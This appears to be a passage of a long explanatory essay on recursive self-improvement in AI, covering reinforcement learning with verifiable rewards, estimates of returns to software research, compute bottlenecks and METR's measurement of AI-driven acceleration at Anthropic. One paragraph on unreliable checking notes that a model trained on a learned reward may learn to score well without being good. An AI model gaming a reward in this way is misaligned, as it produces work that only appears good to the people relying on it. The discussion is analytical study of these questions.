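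For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. The imitating network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard professional corner sequences and later played new variants more often. So a system can learn far more from data it makes itself than from the best human examples.

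Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules are completely known and a computer can finish and score a game in minutes or less. AlphaGo Zero improved only at Go. People designed its learning method, which stayed the same throughout, so this was not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense that Liu and colleagues use.

### One round of training on a mathematics problem

Language models can learn from their own attempts at problems when a verifier checks the answers. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the model in detail. In a made-up example, a round of training might begin with the question, "How many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by neither 2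 nor 5?"

**Attempts.** The model writes 16 separate solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Suppose four of them reach the correct answer, 400. Most of the others get 301 because they subtract the 499 multiples of 2 and the 199 multiples of 5 from 999, which subtracts the 99 multiples of 10 twice.

**Checking.** A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. It ignores the reasoning. (A second reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, makes no difference here if every solution does so.)

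The program gives each solution a score, called an advantage, that compares its reward with those of the whole group of 16. It subtracts the group's average reward from the solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

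The training program changes the weights to make the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely, with a limit on how much one round can change the model. The correct solutions add the 99 back, so the model becomes more likely to do the same in similar problems.

The effect depends on how many solutions are correct:

| Correct solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
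|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a strong effect, but a problem that the model never solves teaches it nothing.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 solutions per problem, or about 5.3 million solutions in all. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody showed it how to reason during this training. Its solutions became much longer, and it increasingly rechecked earlier steps or tried another method. People still contributed a great deal, since the base model had learned from human text and the problems came with known answers.

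*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written problems as well. A single model sets and solves programming tasks. It writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model then works out one of the three from the other two. The reward for setting a task favours tasks that are hard but possible. It is zero if the model always or never solves the task, and otherwise equals the model's failure rate, so a task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875.

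The only example the researchers provided was a program that returns its input unchanged. Yet two models with about 7 billion weights improved their average on six mathematics tests by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although the method trained them only on programming. The better one reached 39.1%. The best model of similar size trained on human-made mathematics problems reached 45.8%, so good human-made problems were still useful. The gains also depended on pretraining. The same method raised the overall average of a Llama model of similar size by only 3.2 points.

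### Does such training add ability?

These results also fit a more modest explanation, that the model could already solve the problems occasionally and RLVR only makes it do so reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

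The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts at each problem. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one test, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

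Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what RLVR can bring out. Training on a stronger model's solutions raised that limit, but this cannot explain how the strongest model improves.

By 2026, researchers were debating which kinds of RLVR add ability, rather than whether any can. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a 7-billion-weight base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but more problems stopped being solvable, which hid the gain. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A problem solved once in eight attempts is already almost certain to be solved within 256, so more practice on it cannot widen the set of solvable problems and only makes the model repeat the solutions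 it already produces most often.

They therefore devised a method that concentrates training on problems the model hardly ever solves:

| | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After ordinary RLVR | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| After Chen and colleagues' method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

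The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to only three of the competition's 30 problems. On the other three tests, with 256 attempts, the new method scored at most 0.4 points above the base model. Still, a model that had reached its upper limit should not have become able to solve any new problems.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed problems from which a model learns nothing because its every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they added 20 detailed solutions by a teacher to problems near the edge of the model's ability, then continued with RLVR. Averaged across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Few solutions were needed, but they came from outside the model, so the training data was only partly self-made.

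Cai and colleagues also cite research in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the range of problems models could solve. Longer training alone is probably not enough. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, increasing training from 5 passes over the problems to 20 barely raised single-attempt success on two hard tests, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

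Some research still supports the modest explanation for ordinary RLVR. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the usual method makes known solutions more reliable but doesn't preserve rare correct ones or discover new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) finds that the training changes a model's final output but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic. But most of this research uses small models, and the leading companies' training runs are much larger and mostly secret.

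Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability, because success on a long task depends heavily on the success rate per step. If training raises that rate from 10% to 90%, a model that would have found a ten-step proof once in ten billion attempts finds it 35% of the time. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how many attempts are practical.

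### The mathematics of 2026

In formal mathematics, a proof-checking program such as Lean is an almost ideal verifier because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how the AI system AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with such a checker. AlphaProof became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

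In 2026, AI systems moved from competition problems to famous open ones. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or advanced about 9% of them. The Xena Project (2026) found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

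*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

No training text contained these proofs, but the models drew on earlier human work to produce them. A committee of outside experts accepted another of OpenAI's results, on the quantum theory of the strong nuclear force, but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). It is unclear how much of the models' success comes from RLVR. Pachocki links the start of groundbreaking mathematics to a pretraining loss of 0.76, which suggests that better pretraining contributed a lot.

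The origin of the ability matters less to the data-limit claim than the result. Developers can train on checked proofs without worrying that they are false, and can get more of them by using more compute. The premise that machine-made data cannot replace human writing therefore looks wrong in mathematics. But a checker establishes only that a theorem is true, not that it is interesting or that its proof is enlightening. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding.

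### Where checking is unreliable or slow

Much valuable work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Guo and colleagues give writing as an example. Developers can train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores as rewards, but the first model may then learn to write answers that score well without being good. To limit this, DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. AlphaGo Zero could train for 40 days without this problem because the rules of Go determine who wins.

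Models do not reliably judge their own text. Zhang and colleagues report that when models repeatedly criticise and revise what they have written, the gains usually stop within a few rounds. Models often fail to correct an error even when shown where it is, and a faulty review can reinforce a mistake.

Some of these limits are temporary. R1 hardly improved on its predecessor at software engineering because the tests took too long to run for large-scale reinforcement learning. Dubois of OpenAI describes how companies have since extended such training to everyday programming. Faster computers and better-organised tests help wherever the checks run on a computer.

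Silver and Sutton argue that any fixed method of producing synthetic data will soon fall behind the model that learns from it, and that AI is entering an "era of experience" in which agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Such data would get harder and more informative as the agent improved, like AlphaGo Zero's opponents. The rewards would come from measurements made outside the computer rather than from a person's opinion of a plan. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate, a tutor from exam results, and a scientific agent from the measured strength of a new material.

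This is a good answer to the objection that models can only recycle what people have written, because an experiment can reveal something nobody knew. It is less convincing as a forecast of fast progress in every field. Measurements can also mislead. For example, a lower resting heart rate does not always mean better health. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust the reward, which would help but bring back some dependence on human judgement.

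The slowness of real-world tests is a harder obstacle to overcome. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of training, or about 19 a second. If testing a new material took one day, a thousand laboratories in parallel would need more than 13 years to run that many tests. A better agent would need far fewer, and it could do part of the work in simulation. But a model that trains in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors, and finding those takes more real tests.

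## Whether better software alone can sustain acceleration

Code, training methods and synthetic data exist inside computers, so a laboratory can use better versions almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that new chips usually need years of manufacturing and construction. So if self-improvement leads to runaway acceleration within months, it will probably do so through software.

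In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the research while the stock of chips stayed the same. They hold the chips fixed to see whether the software feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself, not because they expect chip production to stop.

### Why the threshold is 1

Whether better software alone can sustain acceleration depends mostly on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient. Each doubling of efficiency then requires increasing cumulative research by a factor of only 1.41, and takes 1.41 times as much new work as the previous doubling.

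With fixed chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If r is 2, the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much work as the last one, and twice as many researchers finish it in 0.71 times as long, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, the work also doubles and the pace stays the same. If r is below 1, the work grows faster than the workforce and progress slows.

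| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 12.3 years |

Eth and Davidson settle on six months as the recent doubling time for the efficiency of language model software, between estimates of about eight months for training efficiency and about four for the cost of running a model. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

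The table assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Duplication weakens the effect without moving the threshold. If twice as many researchers make progress only 1.41 times as fast, then with an r of 2 each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, instead of 0.71 times.

Full automation could bring a burst of fast progress even if r were 0.8, though the pace would then decline, because r does not determine how fast research would go at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate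 assumes that expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models.

### The estimates of r

Nobody has run a fully automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips, so researchers estimate r from the history of human research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months and effort every twelve, r is 2.

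*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the main results, including Eth and Davidson's range, an estimate by Davidson and Houlden (2025), an estimate from computer chess by Erdil and colleagues (2024), and two estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Estimate | Central value | Range | Data |
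|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Efficiency gains in several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |

Eth and Davidson's range is wide partly because software improves at very different rates in different fields. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For programs that play Go it doubled every four months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days, though both of these rates were measured over much shorter periods. They also cite a survey of algorithms in general, in which nearly half of the types hardly improved over several decades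 when applied to very large problems.

Chess has the best data of any of these fields because the ratings of chess programs form a continuous record. For the fields of AI, researchers usually have only an average rate of improvement. The best-measured field gives the lowest result, which is awkward for supporters of a software intelligence explosion. However, the range for chess extends above 1, and returns in one narrow game may be a poor guide to returns in language models.

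The estimate of 1.89 is less certain than its range suggests. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing, which leaves out work in other fields that language models later used. For example, the residual connections in modern language models, which let information skip past layers of the network, draw heavily on computer vision research.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Weighted by their shares of research spending, the two inputs together grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew threefold. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, so the researchers' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

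The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the gains that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model, which would make them too low. Most also use training efficiency, although the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently it can use a trained model.

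Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at about 1.39, near the middle of Ho and Whitfill's results, progress that starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. This assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubles the pace and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The result is therefore fairly robust to that assumption, but it requires r to stay well above 1 throughout. Eventually r has to fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits.

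### Tadepalli's two conditions

Estimates of r usually treat AI labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, divides research into many tasks. All of them matter, and progress on one can only partly make up for neglect of another. AI can do some of these tasks and people have to do the rest. The numbers of people and chips are both fixed. Better software helps in two ways:

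- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is the amount of work that a given quantity of compute does on those tasks. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency if AI could already do it.

Two ceilings on research output show why both must improve. Let L be the number of human researchers and X the AI labour that the chips supply, measured in human researchers. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ the ease with which progress on one task replaces progress on another, from 0 (not at all) up to 1. Output can never exceed either of these:

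L + X

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. Even with unlimited AI labour, the second ceiling limits output to about 370 times what people could do alone. If σ were 0, the limit would be only ten times. Greater efficiency cannot raise this ceiling, because people must still do the remaining tenth. Now suppose AI can do nearly all the tasks, but the chips supply only 20 times as much labour as the people. The first ceiling then limits output to 21 times the human level, because taking on more tasks only spreads the same AI labour over more of them.

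Each condition therefore has its own version of r, and acceleration continues only if both are above 1. The lower one eventually determines the pace. Tadepalli shows that both can be estimated from growth rates:

efficiency returns = g_ν ÷ g_R

capability returns = k × s × g_h ÷ ((1 − σ) × g_R)

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth in efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) |
| g_R | Growth in research staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) |
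| g_h | Growth in the length of tasks AI can do | 1.93 (6.9-fold a year) |
| s | Share of that growth due to better software | 0.46 |
| k | Speed at which longer tasks become rare | 1.31 |
| σ | Ease of replacing one task with another | 0.61 |

The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year. The efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, and the capability returns are 3.45.

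Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli bases the second result on METR's measure of the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If researchers know how many working hours go into tasks of each length, they can calculate how much more of the research AI can do as that length grows. With k at 1.31, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

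The value of k comes from only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour gives a k of 0.52, which would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. That is still above the threshold, so the conclusion that capability is improving fast enough does not depend on those 15 tasks alone. A lower σ would also reduce the returns, and the two changes together could bring them below 1.

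To account for all the uncertainties at once, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and nobody knows how likely the values within those ranges are. Tadepalli explicitly rejects reading it as the chance of a software intelligence explosion. The data are also noisy, and they describe past AI development rather than the automated research that the forecast is about. Even someone who fully believed the model could not get a precise probability from them.

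The baseline for efficiency depends heavily on such choices. It is a weighted average of four growth rates. An estimate from the falling price of running models, 1.17, gets half the weight, and three estimates from training (0.99, 0.92 and 0.09) get a sixth each. Without the 0.09 estimate, the efficiency returns would be about 1.26 instead of 1.07. If the research effort included compute for experiments, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, the returns would be 0.80. Both changes are defensible, and either would alter the 49% considerably.

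A more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws. Knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs would together remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the lowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the highest fifth. AI companies would therefore help most by publishing how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling.

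Tadepalli's model leaves out some ways in which an explosion could start or fail. In the model, people always keep some share of the tasks, so it cannot describe full automation. An AI with much better research judgement than any person would be modelled only as more efficient, which may greatly understate its value. The model also omits researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which is probably the most serious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion.

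### Compute for experiments

If the number of chips is fixed, so is the compute for testing new ideas. Whether this stops recursive self-improvement depends on how well more thought can replace more experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for compute, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. They looked at how much more compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used as compute became much cheaper and wages rose between 2014 and 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce compute fairly easily, but if it is below 1, scarce compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

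They got 2.58 when they counted all research compute alike, and −0.10 when they counted only how many experiments it could run at nearly the size of the company's largest models. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because the largest models grew so quickly. A unit of compute became cheaper, but an experiment near the largest scale became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. The companies nevertheless devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If the price is measured per unit of compute, they were replacing people with something cheap, but if it is measured per experiment, they kept paying more for compute because people could not replace it.

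Under the first result, a software intelligence explosion is possible if r is above 1. Under the second, it is possible only if ideas become so much easier to find as software improves that a human team of constant size could produce an explosion by itself. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the dispute. They rest on 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting its value wrong would matter little, but if it changed over time,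 both results could be invalid.

Even a middle position counts against the runaway view. Ho and Whitfill consider an elasticity of exactly 1, where extra researchers always help but help less if compute does not grow with them. Because compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, they cut their estimates of r to a third of their original values. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the others are also below 1.

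Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. That is true when researchers test an idea on a model of fixed ability. But if they have to test it near the largest scale, greater efficiency does not give them more tests, because it improves the largest model and the experiments in the same proportion. A laboratory that could run ten such tests a year can still run only ten if its stock of chips stays the same.

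A better reply is that AI might learn more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full scale gave reliable answers, a laboratory could run 1,000 of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized test. Researchers can already predict some results this way using scaling laws. However, a single improvement raises the number of useful tests only once, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-scale results from small tests to keep the loop accelerating.

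Software progress could still speed up greatly despite a bottleneck. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson considers a standard formula in which compute and researchers are only slightly harder to substitute for each other than in the middle case. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, fitting a year's progress into 12 days. Growing difficulty would eventually slow progress again, but AI could change beyond recognition first. It is not known how strict the real bottleneck is.

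### Gains that depend on scale

Some methods, such as mixture of experts, help mainly in large training runs. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and projected the results to the largest scale. According to Tadepalli, the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, with changes whose value depends on scale contributing a factor of 2,700 and the rest a factor of only 2.6.

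This is a problem for estimates of r because the largest training runs grew rapidly throughout those years. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings only a modest gain in a small run but a larger one in a larger run. Its measured benefit therefore grew as developers bought more chips, even without further research. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would not get this growth and would have to find new ideas that improve performance at the scale it already has.

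Cunningham and colleagues report the same team's yearly rates for pretraining, about 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research effort, these rates give r values of about 0.47 and 1.07. The estimate can therefore be well below the threshold or just above it, depending on the range of scales researchers include.

Supporters of the runaway view can answer that a leading laboratory would start with many chips, so it could use ideas that work only in large runs, and its AI researchers might find many that people had missed. This is a fair answer to an argument based on the 2.6-fold figure alone. But it does not justify returning to the higher estimates, because the historical record does not show how much progress would have continued if the largest runs had stopped growing. To find out, researchers would have to keep looking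 for better methods at a fixed, large scale, which is extremely expensive.

### Training time

The largest training runs can take three months or more, so Ord's generation time sets a limit that r leaves out.

Laboratories can partly get round this by improving an existing model through post-training or better tools, instead of training a new one. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual improvements of this kind often had the same effect in particular areas as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally a hundredfold increase. Laboratories can also use more efficient training methods to finish sooner.

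With the second option, the next generation would arrive sooner but improve by less. Suppose a laboratory makes training four times as efficient. It could use the whole gain to train a much better model, still in 12 weeks. Or it could use a factor of two to cut the time to six weeks, and the other factor of two to double the model's effective compute. If r is only slightly above 1, this trade-off could eliminate most of the acceleration. With higher returns, the laboratory could shorten the runs and still make substantial gains. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far either workaround can go.

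### Tasks left to people

The calculations with r assume that AI already does all the research. Until it does, the work left to humans can hold back the rest, as in Tadepalli's second ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop can sustain itself while people are still part of it. They found that this would require each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports put the actual effect at about 9% since coding agents arrived. By this estimate, the loop was not sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026, though it was getting stronger.

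An explosion may not require full automation. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause one, even if some tasks are hard to automate. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion for software alone, using a model in which the human share of the work never falls to zero. Both results depend on how quickly the human share shrinks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate, and even a few tasks left to humans could matter a great deal if nothing can replace them.

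Acceleration might also come in short bursts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others, especially where results are easy to check. It might quickly improve the programs that control the chips, but if these already use half of the chips' theoretical capacity, they can become at most twice as fast. Progress would then depend on the parts that AI could not yet improve. A value of r measured during such a burst would be high but soon out of date.

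The gains might also stay within AI research. In another of their models, AI gets better at finding efficient algorithms much faster than it gets better at most paid work. Software efficiency then accelerates while broader abilities lag, perhaps because the necessary training data is missing. This would still be a software acceleration, but a much smaller one than the runaway view predicts.

### Rising spending and shrinking benchmark gains

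El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the evidence already refutes recursive self-improvement. Annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion in the early 2020s to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi reasons that if AI were taking over its own improvement, each advance should require less effort.

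The benchmark figures cannot support this conclusion, because MMLU has a maximum score of 100. Guessing earns about 25, and five years of gains at the 2021 rate would add 80.5 points, which is more than the roughly 75 points between guessing and a perfect score. The yearly gains therefore had to shrink, regardless of how the models progressed.

Yearly gains in a test score can shrink even while progress accelerates. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions wrong. The next year's model makes half as many mistakes, the one after that makes a third as many as its predecessor, and the one after that a quarter. Each new model eliminates a larger share of the remaining mistakes, but the score rises from 60% to 80%, 93.3% and 98.3%, so the yearly gains fall from 20 percentage points to 13.3 and then 5.

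The spending figures are more relevant, since they do fit the view that research is getting harder. But a loop can accelerate even when each advance takes more effort than the last. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 78% more work than the one before, but progress still speeds up because the number of AI researchers doubles. El Louadi overlooks this difference between the effort an advance takes and the time it takes. The argument also relies on data from years when people did nearly all the research, so better models could add little to the workforce.

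El Louadi also presents a graph in which the loss of leading models falls smoothly, without accelerating. El Louadi calculated these losses from the growth in training compute and a scaling law rather than measuring them, so the graph could not have shown any acceleration from better methods.

El Louadi makes a stronger case in pointing out that people devised all the major new designs of 2023 to 2025, and that experiments in self-improvement typically levelled off after one or two rounds. This is good evidence that AI was not yet improving itself without people in November 2025, but weak evidence about what would happen once AI could do most of the research.

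### Adding chip production to the loop

In reality, the stock of chips will keep growing, and AI can help it grow. Engineers already use AI to help design chips, and Chan and colleagues suggest that it could also speed up development of the robotics needed to automate chip production. More chips would allow for more AI researchers, more experiments and larger training runs, which would ease several of the bottlenecks at once.

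Better models also bring in more revenue, which a company can spend on more chips to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. In their model, the strengths of the separate loops add up, and acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.8 would die out alone, but spending loops with a combined strength of 0.3 would bring the total to 1.1. An r below 1 therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion that includes hardware. It would probably take years rather than months, though, because even a company with unlimited money has to wait for new chip factories and power stations to be built.

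## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Most estimates of how strong the self-improvement loop is are based on years when people did nearly all the research. By 2026, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code, so researchers could look directly for its effect on the pace of progress. But the companies hold most of the data and publish little of it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

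The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The scores covered unreleased models, though METR did not try these models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Unreleased models matter because a model can already be helping to build its successor before the public hears of it.

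METR measured capability mainly with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pace of progress is the number of points that the company's models gain per year. METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
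| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the third row comes from other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence other than the scores, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

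dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, that a steady rise on such an index already corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. A one-time increase in the line's slope therefore means faster exponential growth. Growth would be super-exponential only if the slope kept increasing, which can't be inferred from a single increase.

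METR is more sure that the acceleration is real than about what caused it. It guesses that AI currently accounts for about 80% of it. METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that AI help had led them to try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

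AI was mostly helping people do research rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Such help counts as recursive self-improvement in Ord's inclusive sense, but probably not in Liu and colleagues' stricter sense.

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, but acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's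 work.

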